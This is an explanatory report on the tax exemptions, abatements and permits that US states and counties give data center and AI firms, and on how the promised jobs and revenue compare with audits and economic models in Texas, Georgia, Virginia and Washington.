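# What AI Firms Promise Governments in Return for Tax Breaks, Permits and Light Regulation, and What They Deliver

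## What is promised, what is given in return, and how a promise can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest now cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies that build data centers ask governments for tax breaks, permits and connections to the electricity grid. Companies that develop AI also ask officials to clear their corporate plans and to refrain from regulating their products. Anything of value that a government grants these companies is a *concession*. In return, the companies promise jobs, investment, tax revenue, affordable power and safe technology, and politicians who favor the projects repeat or enlarge these promises.

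It is hard to tell whether the companies deliver, mostly because people mean different things by "the promise". For the same building, it can mean an announcement of a thousand jobs, an economist's forecast or a clause in a county contract.

### What governments give, and for what

Most US states offer data centers a *sales-tax exemption* on servers, building materials and sometimes electricity. In some states it also covers replacement equipment, so the saving recurs when operators replace their servers, typically every three to five years. Legislators expect investment and jobs in exchange and often write minimums into the law. In *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, Miller (2026) counts 32 states that require a minimum investment and 17 that require a minimum number of jobs, ranging from 5 to 50.

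A *tax abatement* lowers a tax, most often a local property tax, for a set period. The firm may agree to return part of the saving each year as a payment in lieu of taxes. Local officials who grant abatements usually want revenue as much as jobs. A data center and its servers can be worth more than all the other property on the county's tax roll, so even a fraction of the normal tax on them is a large sum.

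Other tax and price breaks include special utility rates and credits against corporate income tax, which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities lists in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The AI Now Institute, which opposes these subsidies, adds special economic zones and a federal rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once in its reform proposals, *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. Support for such concessions has weakened. In 2026 Maine repealed all its data center subsidies, and the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies.

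A government can grant permits and grid connections without losing revenue, but developers cannot build without them, and other electricity customers may end up paying for the new lines and power stations. Developers therefore make promises about power bills, reliability and water. For a campus in Childress, Texas, the data center developer Crusoe (2026) said that on-site solar panels and batteries would make the grid more reliable, and that a closed-loop cooling system would use water efficiently. Some states prefer rules to promises, and are considering separate electricity rates for very large users so that other customers do not pay to connect them.

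AI developers seek two further concessions that do not involve tax. One is legal clearance, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when they let it restructure in 2025. The other is a legislature's decision to leave the industry without binding rules. In return, developers mostly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and run the business for the public's benefit. A regulator can write such promises into an enforceable undertaking, but many are *voluntary commitments*, public pledges to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own if the firm breaks them.

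### Headline, forecast and contract

The *headline promise* is the benefit that a firm or politician announces to the public. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years and would "create hundreds of thousands of American jobs". At the White House the same day, President Trump spoke of "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately", as Just Security reported. In 2026 Trump told towns that welcomed data centers to expect "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers* compared that claim with the record, which was less favorable. Nobody can check claims this broad without first settling on a list of sites, a date and a definition of a job.

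Announcements for single sites are easier to work with. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 once the facility is running. Google announced over 1,000 contract jobs for a campus expansion in Alabama but gave no exact number of new operating jobs.

A *modelled forecast* is an economist's estimate of what a project will do for the wider economy. It usually comes from an *input-output model*, which multiplies the project's spending and jobs by fixed ratios. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), a fact sheet about an eight-building campus in that Texas city, contains both a headline promise and a forecast. The promise is 400 "new direct jobs", which matches the sheet's anticipated minimum of 50 per building. The forecast, by the economist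 Ray Perryman, is $330.6 million in gross product each year, which can't be checked by counting, as the jobs can. It also matters who publishes or pays for a forecast. The Abilene corporation exists to attract industry to the city, whereas in Georgia the state auditor has commissioned similar modelling from a university.

The *contractual minimum* is what a firm must deliver, under an agreement or a statute, to keep its concession. It can be very small compared with the project. In 2026 Haskell County, in rural Texas, signed a tax abatement with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, which may build up to seven phases of data centers. For ten years after each phase opens, the county forgives its property tax on the new buildings and equipment, except the part that services county debt. During the first ten-year period, the company instead pays $10 million a year or a quarter of the forgiven tax, whichever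 is larger, plus some smaller contributions.

In return, the company must invest $1 billion and create 50 full-time jobs. The 50 jobs are for the whole site, however many phases the company builds, and contractors' staff count toward the total. If only 40 people work there, the company's annual payment rises by the missing fraction, in this case a fifth. The shortfall is not a breach of the agreement, but the company can use this remedy for no more than two years running. The company can also qualify for a second ten-year abatement by expanding or modernizing. The parties agreed that replacing old servers with new ones, a "server refresh", counts as modernizing, and they dropped the job requirement for that second decade.

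The county has a *clawback*, a clause that makes a firm repay a concession if it misses its contractual minimum. After giving notice and time to fix the default, the county can end the agreement and recover the tax it has forgiven, with interest, minus what the company has already paid under the agreement. The county cannot make the company build. The company may decide against any or all phases, and until the end of 2030 it may end the agreement without liability.

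Haskell DC Owner, LLC is not an AI developer, and it may lease its buildings to tenants who own the servers inside. Such arrangements are common. BTW Media reported that at Childress, a company named Lancium owns the land and will manage the energy supply, Crusoe will design, build and operate the data center, and a large technology company that neither has named will use it. So one firm may make the headline promise, another may save the tax and a third may sign the contract. If an AI developer announces jobs that never appear, it may not have broken any agreement, because it may never have signed one.

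### Counting jobs

*Construction jobs* last until the facility is built, and *permanent jobs* involve running it. Contracts differ on which jobs count. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Final JETI Agreement*, a template for another Texas tax incentive, excludes construction work from the jobs a company must create and defines a full-time job as at least 1,600 hours a year. Georgia counts only "quality jobs", which must offer at least 30 hours a week and pay at least 110 percent of the county's average wage.

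Economists then add jobs beyond the project itself. *Direct jobs* are at the project, *indirect jobs* are at its suppliers, and *induced jobs* are at the businesses where workers spend their wages. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), the university study for Georgia's auditor, estimated that running the state's data centers supported 5,471 jobs in 2025, of which only 1,873 were direct. The other 1,815 indirect and 1,783 induced jobs were calculated from the model's ratios, because there is no payroll to check for them.

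All of these are *gross jobs*, meaning they include work that would have existed without the concession. To exclude that work, an evaluator needs the *but-for share*, the fraction of subsidized projects that would not have happened there without the subsidy. Justice and Shepherd put it at 30 percent for Georgia, where an earlier study of the same exemption had assumed 90 percent. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 estimates for business incentives of all kinds and concluded that a typical incentive sways the location decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive it. Firms themselves tend to claim a share of 100 percent. The Haskell agreement, for instance, includes a recital that the company "would not develop the Project" without the abatement. That may be true, but an applicant for a tax break has a strong incentive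 to sign such a statement even if it is false.

Even auditors can easily confuse gross jobs with jobs due to a concession. In December 2025, Georgia's auditor reported that the state had received 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs in exchange for its exemption. Three weeks later, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, in its revised summary *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), cut the figures to 30 percent of their original values, 8,505 and 1,641. The public broadcaster GPB then reported, in *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026), that data centers had "actually produced" the lower numbers. This was also wrong, because the lower numbers count only the jobs that the state could attribute to its tax break. If the 30 percent applies evenly, only about 560 of the 1,641 operations jobs are at a data center.

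Calculating *net jobs* also requires subtracting displacement. If an electrician leaves a local contractor for a data center, the county gains a job only if the contractor hires a replacement who would otherwise have had no job there.

### One project, several verdicts

Suppose a developer announces 1,000 jobs, 900 in construction and 100 permanent. It signs a contract that commits it to 50 jobs, and employs 80 people once the site is running. The county forgives $24 million in tax. Suppose also that the developer had a 70 percent chance of coming without the subsidy, which makes the but-for share for projects like this one 30 percent. The project is invented, but its proportions would all be plausible in a real one.

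| Yardstick | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual minimum | 80 jobs against 50 | 160% |
| Permanent jobs announced | 80 against 100 | 80% |
| All jobs announced | 80 against 1,000 | 8% |
| Permanent jobs due to the subsidy | 80 × 0.3 | 24 |
| Cost per permanent job | $24 million ÷ 80 | $300,000 |
| Cost per permanent job due to the subsidy | $24 million ÷ 24 | $1 million |

The developer can accurately say that it beat its commitment by 60 percent, and an opponent can accurately say that 920 of the 1,000 announced jobs are gone. The opponent's figure is a little unfair because construction jobs end when construction does, but the developer chose to include them in the total it announced. The figure of 24 extra jobs is an average over many such projects, before any allowance for displacement. In any single project, either the developer came because of the subsidy and all 80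 jobs are extra, or it would have come anyway and none are.

The county treasurer will care more about the *fiscal return*, the tax revenue that a government gets back for each dollar of tax it gives up. If the project pays $12 million in other taxes, the return looks like 50 cents. (Virginia's legislative auditors calculated 48 cents for that state's exemption, according to *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (Cardinal News, 2026).) If the treasurer counts only the 30 percent of that revenue due to the subsidy, the return falls to 15 cents. Arguably the cost should fall too, because a developer who stayed away would have paid no tax for the county to forgive. The expected loss is then $16.8 million and the return about 21 cents, which is still poor, though the change of method has raised it by 40 percent.

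### Three questions for the evidence

Checking whether a promise was kept is a matter of counting, provided that someone has specified what to count and by when. Unlike most headline promises, contracts and statutes usually specify both, so auditors can most easily check the smallest promises. A good compliance record may therefore mean only that little was required. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026), which favors the exemptions, concedes that the largest data centers often meet the requirements easily.

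Auditors can count the benefits, but to judge whether the concession caused them, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, for example by looking at similar places that offered no subsidy. Every such estimate involves assumptions that a critic can dispute.

Whether a tax break was worth its cost depends on what the government would have done instead. Justice and Shepherd worked out how much economic activity Georgia would have supported by collecting the tax and spending it on schools, health care and other services, a comparison that people promoting a project have little reason to make. A project can also raise neighbors' power bills or harm their water or air, and these effects fall outside the government's budget. The National Taxpayers Union disputes the assumption that the state should collect this tax. It notes that states generally exempt factory machinery from sales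 tax without requiring jobs or investment from the manufacturer, and it regards such exemptions as ordinary tax design. If servers deserve the same treatment, much of the "forgone" revenue is tax the state should not have charged anyway. This is a serious argument about sales tax design, but it is a weaker excuse for a missed promise, because a firm that accepted an exemption on condition of creating jobs is still obliged to create them.

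Similar questions apply to pledges about AI safety. A firm may keep a pledge to test its models, but if it would have run the same tests anyway to protect its customers and reputation, the government got little in return for regulating lightly. It is even harder to estimate what the government gave up, which is the protection a binding rule would have provided, and no budget office publishes such an estimate.

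## Economic models used to justify tax breaks

Budget offices and trade associations publish estimates of what data center tax breaks bring in, and most of these come from input-output models. Economists calculate the estimates from a handful of inputs. Changing one of them, the but-for share (the share of investment that would not have happened without the tax break), can change the result threefold.

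### From spending to jobs

In a hypothetical state, a company pays local builders $100 million for a data center. Government statistics show that a typical business there spends 25 cents of every dollar it receives at other businesses in the state. Its workers and owners spend another 15 cents at local shops, clinics and restaurants. The builders' $100 million leads to $40 million of sales for other businesses, which leads to another $16 million of sales, and so on. If businesses employ five people for every $1 million of sales, the first $100 million supports 500 jobs and the next $40 million supports 200 more, with smaller numbers in each later round.

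| Round | Sales in the state | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | $100 million | 500 |
| Second | $40 million | 200 |
| Third | $16 million | 80 |
| Fourth | $6.4 million | 32 |
| All later rounds | $4.3 million | 21 |
| Total | $166.7 million | 833 |

A quicker way to get the total is to divide $100 million by 1 − 0.4. Leaving out household spending gives $100 million ÷ 0.75, or $133.3 million. The $33.3 million above the original spending is the indirect effect, which supports 167 jobs, and the remaining $33.3 million of the total is the induced effect, which supports another 167. Real models replace the 40 cents with a table of ratios, A, covering every pair of industries, and multiply the original spending by the matrix (I − A)⁻¹ instead of dividing. The most common software for this is IMPLAN. In their study for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, Justice and Shepherd used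 it to estimate that $1 million of data center construction supports 4.75 direct jobs and 8.5 jobs in total, which is close to the invented numbers used here.

The models exclude money that leaves the state, which economists call leakage. For data centers, leakage is very large. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), puts construction at only about 20 percent of the industry's capital investment in the state. Another 68 percent went to computers and mechanical equipment, mostly from companies outside Virginia. An economist who applied the ratios for construction to the full price of a campus could overstate the number of jobs about fivefold.

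The calculation doesn't test whether the $100 million is new to the state. It gives 833 jobs even if the company would have built there without a tax break. Attributing all of those jobs to the tax break assumes a but-for share of 100 percent. If the share is 30 percent, the tax break accounts for 250 of them.

The model also assumes an unlimited supply of workers, as if every electrician on the site had been idle. This is partly true over several years. An electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from data centers had helped raise its apprentice numbers from 300 to 500 per course. But a construction contractor said that data centers made up a third to a half of its current projects, and some of those crews would surely have been building something else. The model also leaves out the forgone tax and any health or environmental costs unless an economist adds them.

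### Texas: a broad definition of a data center job

Some of the largest estimates are in PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the accounting firm prepared for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. For Texas in 2024, PwC estimated that 103,700 direct jobs contributed $26.1 billion to gross domestic product (GDP). With indirect and induced jobs included, the totals rose to 428,660 jobs and $65.8 billion.

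Even most of the direct jobs are not what a county commissioner would picture as data center jobs. PwC counts jobs in a federal industry category that includes data processing and web hosting, plus parts of neighboring IT industries that provide similar services. It also counts part-time and self-employed workers. A Census Bureau series, which also includes web hosting and a few related fields, showed 47,856 jobs in Texas in 2024, according to Axios' *Tech boom brings data center jobs to Texas* (2025).

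The gap is wider when compared with estimates of staff at the data centers themselves. PwC put direct employment in 2023 at 47,870 in Virginia and 46,420 in Georgia. JLARC estimated just over 8,000 full-time jobs in Virginia, including contractors, and Justice and Shepherd projected 1,873 in Georgia in 2025. If the proportion in Texas is similar to either state's, roughly 4,000 to 17,000 of the 103,700 people work at the data centers themselves. This range is a crude extrapolation, but it is probably closer to the number of jobs that voters would consider data center jobs.

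By PwC's own figures, direct jobs in Texas fell by 160 between 2023 and 2024, while the total rose by 54,340. Capital spending, meaning construction and equipment, accounted for 48,980 of the increase. Those jobs last only as long as companies keep spending at that pace.

PwC describes the jobs as "supported", not newly created, and warns that its model does not account for price changes or supply shortages. It also says the analysis "does not assess policy outcomes". The study is a reasonable attempt to measure the size of a broadly defined industry, but it offers no evidence on whether Texas needed a tax break to attract that industry.

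### Virginia: a better loss than most

JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, commissioned the Weldon Cooper Center at the University of Virginia to run the IMPLAN economic model on the spending that companies reported to the state between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, adjusted for data centers that do not use the tax exemption. The center estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of GDP a year. About 15,000 of the jobs come from operations, including 4,400 data center employees (about 6 percent of the 74,000), and the other 59,000 come from construction. JLARC therefore concluded that the industry must keep growing for the state to keep the same benefit.

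An industry-backed study reached a similar job total but a much larger dollar figure. The Northern Virginia Technology Council's *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output* measures output, which is total sales. If a steel mill sells to a fabricator, the fabricator sells to a builder, and the builder sells the finished building, output includes the price of the steel three times, while GDP includes it once. Justice and Shepherd say output figures get the most media attention because they are the largest.

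JLARC then compared the exemption with Virginia's other incentives. Each $1 million of exempted tax added 84 jobs and $10 million of state GDP, compared with 58 jobs and $9 million for the average incentive. The state recovered 48 cents in revenue per dollar exempted, compared with 41 cents for the average incentive. Cardinal News noted that only grants produced more jobs per dollar, and that other kinds of tax exemption produced less than a quarter as many.

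The Data Center Coalition read the review as confirming that the exemption drives investment and jobs. JLARC itself rated the exemption "moderate" and wrote that, like most incentives, it does not pay for itself. Both readings are defensible. The ranking gives a state that has already decided to subsidize some industry a reason to choose data centers over some others, but no reason to prefer a subsidy to keeping the money.

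The 48 cents also depends on how many of the data centers came because of the exemption. JLARC's 2019 study of the same exemption assumed that 90 percent did. If the 48 cents rests on the same assumption, lowering the share to 30 percent would reduce the figure to 16 cents.

### Georgia: the missing 30 percent

Georgia's auditors first credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs, then cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641. The revision inadvertently showed how much this share matters. WABE reported the first version under the headline *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

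GPB reported that the auditors gave no reason for the correction at the time. The tables in the full study did not change. Staff later told WSB-TV (2026) that they had made a calculation error while writing the summary and that the study itself was correct.

Both corrected job figures are 30 percent of the originals, and so are the corrected figures for value added, the contribution to GDP. This shows that the auditors had copied gross totals from the study without applying the 30 percent but-for share. The mistake was easy to make because Justice and Shepherd apply that share when they calculate value added and tax revenue for each year, but their job tables show all the jobs the industry supports.

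The correction did not tidy up the money. Several figures for fiscal year 2025 are still in circulation, and they do not obviously agree.

| Published figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $474.2 million | State sales tax forgone |
| $41.5 million | Extra state tax due to the exemption: $34.6 million from construction and $6.9 million from operations, after the 30 percent adjustment |
| −$432.6 million | Net effect on the state budget |
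| 207% return (full study) | ($1,329 million value added − $433 million net cost) ÷ $433 million |
| 289% return (revised summary) | $1,252 million value added ÷ $433 million net cost |
| 4% fiscal return (revised summary) | Unclear; $41.5 million ÷ $474.2 million is 8.8% |
| $227.2 million "tax revenue" (WSB-TV) | Apparently $474.2 million minus the $247.0 million value added by operations |

The two large returns differ mainly because Justice and Shepherd subtract the cost before dividing and the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts does not. Subtracting the cost would lower the summary's 289 percent to about 190 percent. The WSB-TV figure seems to be an error, since the $474.2 million was never revenue. The best estimate of the fiscal return is just under 9 cents on the dollar. It rises to 12.5 cents if the cost includes only tax on the 70 percent of activity that would have happened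 anyway.

The program's 289 percent return is so much higher than its 9 percent return because it divides private income, mostly wages and profits, by public money. Almost any government spending looks good on that measure, so it is more useful to compare the exemption with another use of the same funds. Justice and Shepherd estimated that collecting the $474 million and spending it on schools, health care and other services would support about 10,400 jobs. That is far fewer than the uncorrected estimate of 33,821 jobs for the exemption, but slightly more than the corrected estimate of 10,146.

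The exemption still generates about twice as much value added as the public spending would. The comparison is also slightly biased against the exemption, because 30 percent of the projects would not have come to Georgia, and would have paid nothing, if the state had charged the tax. With 70 percent of the revenue, the state could support about 7,300 jobs. However, 84 percent of the exemption's jobs are in construction, and the model leaves out the value of the work the teachers and nurses would have done.

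Georgia's 2022 evaluation had used Virginia's figure of 90 percent because hardly any companies had yet claimed the exemption. Justice and Shepherd could replace that figure with a statistical estimate from data on actual projects. Putting the 90 percent figure back into the new study shows how much of the difference between the two states could come from this input.

| | Virginia's exemption | Georgia's, at 30% | Georgia's, at 90% |
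|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per $1 million forgone | 84 | 21 | 64 |
| State revenue per $1 forgone | 48¢ | 9¢ | 26¢ |

Including local taxes can push the result higher still. Justice and Shepherd describe a 2025 study for the research arm of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, also using IMPLAN, that counted local taxes and found $2.10 in tax receipts for every dollar forgone. The Georgia and Virginia figures leave local taxes out.

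### Forecasts of cost

Estimates of the exemptions' cost have been no more reliable than estimates of their benefits. When Texas created its exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million in the next two-year budget. The state now projects a cost of more than $3 billion for 2028–29, over 200 times as much (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*).

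Nobody in 2013 could have foreseen the AI boom, but forecasts over much shorter periods have also been wrong. In February 2023, the Texas comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal year 2025. Less than two years later, the estimate for that year was $1 billion. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) collects this and similar cases for Good Jobs First, a research group that wants states to cancel the exemptions. In Illinois, the annual cost rose from $10 million in 2020 to about $370 million in 2023.

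Georgia's budget office expected the state's two data center exemptions to cost about $327 million in state and local tax revenue in 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Justice and Shepherd project that just one of the exemptions will cost $625 million in state tax revenue alone that year.

Some states did not know how much revenue they had already lost to data center tax exemptions. Virginia first estimated the cost for fiscal year 2022 at $81 million, then revised it to $411 million using a new method. Companies there must now report their exempt purchases to the state. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reported that data centers had received $2.7 billion in the ten years to 2024, 53 percent of Virginia's spending on economic development incentives. LeRoy and Tarczynska found that 12 of the 32 states with such exemptions did not publish their cost.

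They blame the design of the exemptions as well as the growth of the industry. Legislators wrote the eligibility rules when data centers were smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies, and no state caps what a company can save or what the program can cost in a year. AI processors also cost more than the ones they replace.

The exemption's cost also reflects rising investment, so a higher cost doesn't by itself make it a worse deal. But if the return stays the same, the state loses more money as the exemption grows. At Virginia's return of 48 cents per dollar, a $14 million exemption loses about $7 million and a $3 billion exemption loses about $1.6 billion. The return may also fall as the cost rises. Justice and Shepherd suggest that exemptions become less effective as more states offer them and as established markets attract builders without tax breaks.

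### Would the industry leave, and who gets the property tax?

The companies mainly argue that exemptions keep them reinvesting. They plan over 15 to 20 years, and their representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting Virginia's exemption expire would make it harder to attract new data centers and keep existing ones. The exemption initially saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a typical building, or about 4 to 5 percent of the $250 million to $325 million it costs to build and equip, and saves more with each new set of servers. JLARC also noted that the only major US markets in states that charge the tax, California and northern New Jersey, are smaller than their locations would suggest.

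This evidence is suggestive, though land and power are also expensive in both places. Electricity makes up about three-quarters of a data center's operating expenses. Justice and Shepherd report that companies usually consider tax breaks only after shortlisting sites. At that stage, a saving of 4 or 5 percent could well decide which of two similar counties a company chooses. People in the industry told them that an exemption may not "seal the deal" but the lack of one can "kill the deal".

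Both sides may be right, one at the state level and the other nationally. In 2009 Apple was leaning toward Virginia for a data center until North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia then adopted its own exemption. The tax break may have won North Carolina the data center, but it probably didn't increase the number built nationally. By 2024, 34 states had an exemption and four more had no sales tax, so much of what each state gives up now only offsets what its neighbors offer.

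The argument from local revenue is stronger. Data centers supplied 31 percent of Loudoun County's revenue in fiscal year 2023, which helped the county lower its real estate tax rate, and Mecklenburg County used its data center revenue to build schools. NVTC calculated that data centers in Loudoun pay $26 in local tax for every dollar of local services they use. They use few services because they have few employees, who add few children to schools and few cars to the roads. But the ratio leaves out the sales tax that Virginia gives up, and Loudoun, the largest data center market in the world, may not be typical.

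In a more ordinary case, from Georgia, Justice and Shepherd combined four projects near Atlanta into one "representative" complex, which would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax but pay $27.8 million after local abatements. The state's 4 percent sales tax on its $1.81 billion of equipment would be about $72 million. If the complex held its value, it would pay $139 million in property tax over five years, roughly the life of the servers.

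With a but-for share of 30 percent, the exemption accounts for $42 million of that property tax, against $51 million in sales tax lost from complexes that would have come anyway. This rough estimate favors the exemption because it ignores depreciation and the local sales tax that Georgia also waives. Even so, the result is far closer to break-even than 9 cents on the dollar. However, the state bears most of the loss, while the county gets the gain.

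Counties can also lose the gain by lowering their taxes to compete for data centers. JLARC calculated that a Virginia locality would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from a data center with $150 million of taxable computer equipment, depending on the locality's tax rate and depreciation schedule.

The Texas Association of Business told a legislative committee that data centers generate more than $3 billion a year in state and local tax, "far outweighing the cost of current incentives". The exemption cost about $1 billion in fiscal year 2025. At those figures, it pays for itself if it attracted at least a third of the industry's activity in Texas, or a quarter if the cost includes only tax the state would have collected without the exemption. Georgia's figure of 30 percent falls between the two, and the top of Bartik's range for incentives in general is 25 percent.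 If the cost rises to $1.5 billion a year, as Texas projects for 2028–29, the thresholds rise to a half and a third unless revenue also grows.

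## State audits of companies that received tax breaks

A compliance audit is simpler than an economic model because it doesn't require estimating a but-for share. An official compares the jobs and dollars that the company delivered with the contractual minimums, and withdraws the tax break if either falls short. In July 2026, Texas officials reported the findings of their first 20 data center audits to legislators. That month, Washington State's legislative auditor published a broader review, which also considered whether a tax break had achieved the legislature's goals.

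### From certification to repayment

A company that wants the Texas sales-tax exemption applies to the comptroller, the state's chief tax official. According to the comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, the company must commit to a minimum number of jobs and a minimum investment, and submit a plan for meeting them, which the state keeps confidential. Once the comptroller certifies the site, the company stops paying the 6.25 percent state sales tax on electricity, software, servers, cooling systems and most other equipment.

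| | Data center | Large data center project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 100,000 square feet | 250,000 square feet |
| Jobs | 20 | 40 |
| Investment over five years | $200 million | $500 million |
| Length of exemption | 10 or 15 years | Up to 20 years |
| State sales tax on the minimum investment | $12.5 million | $31.3 million |
| Tax per required job | $625,000 | $781,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are the minimum investment multiplied by the 6.25 percent sales tax rate. They are too high if some of the money buys land, which carries no sales tax, and too low if a company spends more than the minimum or uses a lot of electricity. Owners of the larger projects must also pay the grid operator to reserve 20 megawatts of transmission capacity, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

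The company has five years from certification to spend the money and fill the jobs. According to the Texas Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions*, a qualifying job provides at least 1,820 hours of work a year, pays at least 120 percent of the county's average wage and lasts at least five years. If a worker leaves, the employer has 120 days to hire a replacement. Contractors' staff count if a contract permanently assigns their positions to the site, according to the statute as reproduced on FindLaw. Jobs moved from another Texas county do not count, though this rule excludes only the most obvious kind of displacement.

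The comptroller audits each site at its fifth anniversary, then checks the jobs every year until each has lasted five years. A company that fills its last job at the end of year five therefore meets the jobs requirement at the end of year ten, which is also when the exemption expires for the smallest qualifying investments. Before the first audit, the state relies largely on information from the company. Officials told senators that companies initially certify their own eligibility, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas lawmakers question billions in tax breaks for data centers* (2026).

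A company that misses any requirement loses its certification and owes the sales tax on everything it bought tax-free, plus a penalty and interest from the date of each purchase. Virginia also demands repayment from companies that miss its minimum, which WYDaily (2025) gives as $150 million and 50 jobs. Haskell County's agreement is more lenient, since a company with too few workers can pay extra for a time instead.

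Under the Texas rule, a company with 19 jobs owes as much as a company with none, so the rule gives companies a strong reason to reach 20 jobs but no reason to add more. The state also risks being unable to collect what it is owed, because it forgives the tax first and checks later, and by the fifth year the company may have run out of money. Texas could avoid this by collecting the tax and refunding it after the company passes an audit, though companies would then have to finance the tax in the meantime.

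### Six breaches in 20 Texas audits

By July 27, 2026, when the Texas Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on the exemption, the comptroller had certified 138 data centers and audited 20. Six of the 20 had broken their terms and will have to repay the tax. At least four had not created the required jobs, The Texas Tribune reported. One had not built enough floor space, and the owner of another told the state that a required power agreement had fallen through.

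Other accounts of the hearing differ slightly. *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026), a bulletin from the law firm Holland & Knight, attributes all six breaches to a shortfall in jobs. Texas Public Radio counts six projects that either failed to comply or withdrew. The Tribune's breakdown is the most specific, so "at least four" is the safest figure for breaches involving jobs.

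Six out of 20 is 30 percent, but 20 is a small sample. If it were a random draw from a large group of data centers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's breach rate would be about 12 to 54 percent. At a true rate of 12 percent, an auditor would find six or more breaches in 20 only about once in 40 tries, and at 54 percent, finding six or fewer would be just as unlikely. Applied to all 138 sites, the range is 16 to 75 breaches. Counting only the four known failures on jobs, the rate is 20 percent and the interval is about 6 to 44 percent.

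The comptroller did not draw the 20 at random, so the real uncertainty is greater. Audits come at the fifth anniversary, so they mostly cover the oldest sites. Only 10 data centers held the exemption in the first six years after the law took effect in 2014, according to FOX 4's *Texas lawmakers reconsider tax incentives for data centers*. In 2026, the comptroller had approved 59 by late July and expected to approve about 10 more each month. Most companies now using the exemption have therefore never been audited.

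Newer sites could do better or worse. Many are far larger, and a campus like the one in Abilene, where at least 50 jobs are expected per building, should easily reach 40 jobs. But a boom may also attract developers who haven't secured a tenant or enough power, and some of their projects will probably fail altogether.

The count may also overstate the failure rate. If the owner reported the lost power agreement before the fifth anniversary, that project entered the sample early, while projects that were on schedule did not. Without that project, there are five breaches in 19, or 26 percent. But some of the 14 companies that passed may still have to keep their workers for several more years, and could fail to do so.

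Despite these doubts, at least four companies that had committed to invest $200 million or more could not fill the few jobs required of them within five years. Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators he did not know how many jobs a data center creates, only that some "have difficulty achieving the 20" jobs required. The National Taxpayers Union could still be right that the largest data centers easily meet such requirements if most of the failures were at smaller sites.

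A breach does not necessarily cost the state money. If the comptroller recovers the tax with interest, Texas ends up with more revenue from a company that broke its promise than from an identical company that kept it. The breach rate therefore helps in judging how far to trust a company's commitment, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the exemption is worth more than $3 billion every two years.

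### Washington's urban data centers

*2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) examined a sales-tax exemption that Washington introduced in 2022 for data centers in King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, the area around Seattle. Owners claimed four exemption certificates and their tenants claimed six. Between 2023 and 2026 they saved an estimated $42.4 million. They reported adding 53 permanent jobs at family wages and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. They used the exemption only to refurbish existing data centers.

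Dividing $42.4 million by 53 gives $800,000 per permanent job. That ratio leaves out the construction work and the extra taxes. Whitaker and colleagues found that the data centers paid more property tax after refurbishment, and probably more public utility tax. The ratio also assumes that a job's benefits must cover its whole cost within about three years, though the job may last for decades. If refurbishment kept an old data center from closing, the 53 also excludes the jobs it saved.

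The ratio also makes the exemption look better than it was because it relies on the companies' own job count and credits all 53 jobs to the tax break. If Georgia's figure of 30 percent for the share that would not have happened without the tax break applied around Seattle, the exemption would account for about 16 of the jobs, at roughly $2.7 million each.

The auditor recommended letting the exemption expire because no one had used it to build a new data center. This is a little harsh on the companies, because when the legislature set the terms of the review, it asked about investment in refurbished and existing data centers as well as new ones (van Moorsel and Thomas, 2025, *2026 tax preference performance reviews*). Refurbishment became irrelevant only in 2026, when legislators limited the exemption to new construction. By then they had also removed replacement servers from the exemption,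 and the auditor thought new construction increasingly unlikely.

Washington's auditors do not routinely reject tax breaks. In *Overview*, Chen, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) recommended continuing five of the seven they reviewed that year, including one for large private airplanes owned by people from other states. The only other tax break they would let expire had never been used.

### The rural program and its shrinking job requirement

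Washington State created a tax exemption for rural data centers in 2010, during the slump after the financial crisis. Supporters promised well-paid, long-term jobs in struggling farm counties. When a sponsor of the bill asked a developer's lobbyist what benefits to list in a press release, the lobbyist first named an "immediate stimulus of jobs", according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times. The original law required each data center to create at least 35 permanent jobs that paid 150 percent of the area's average income.

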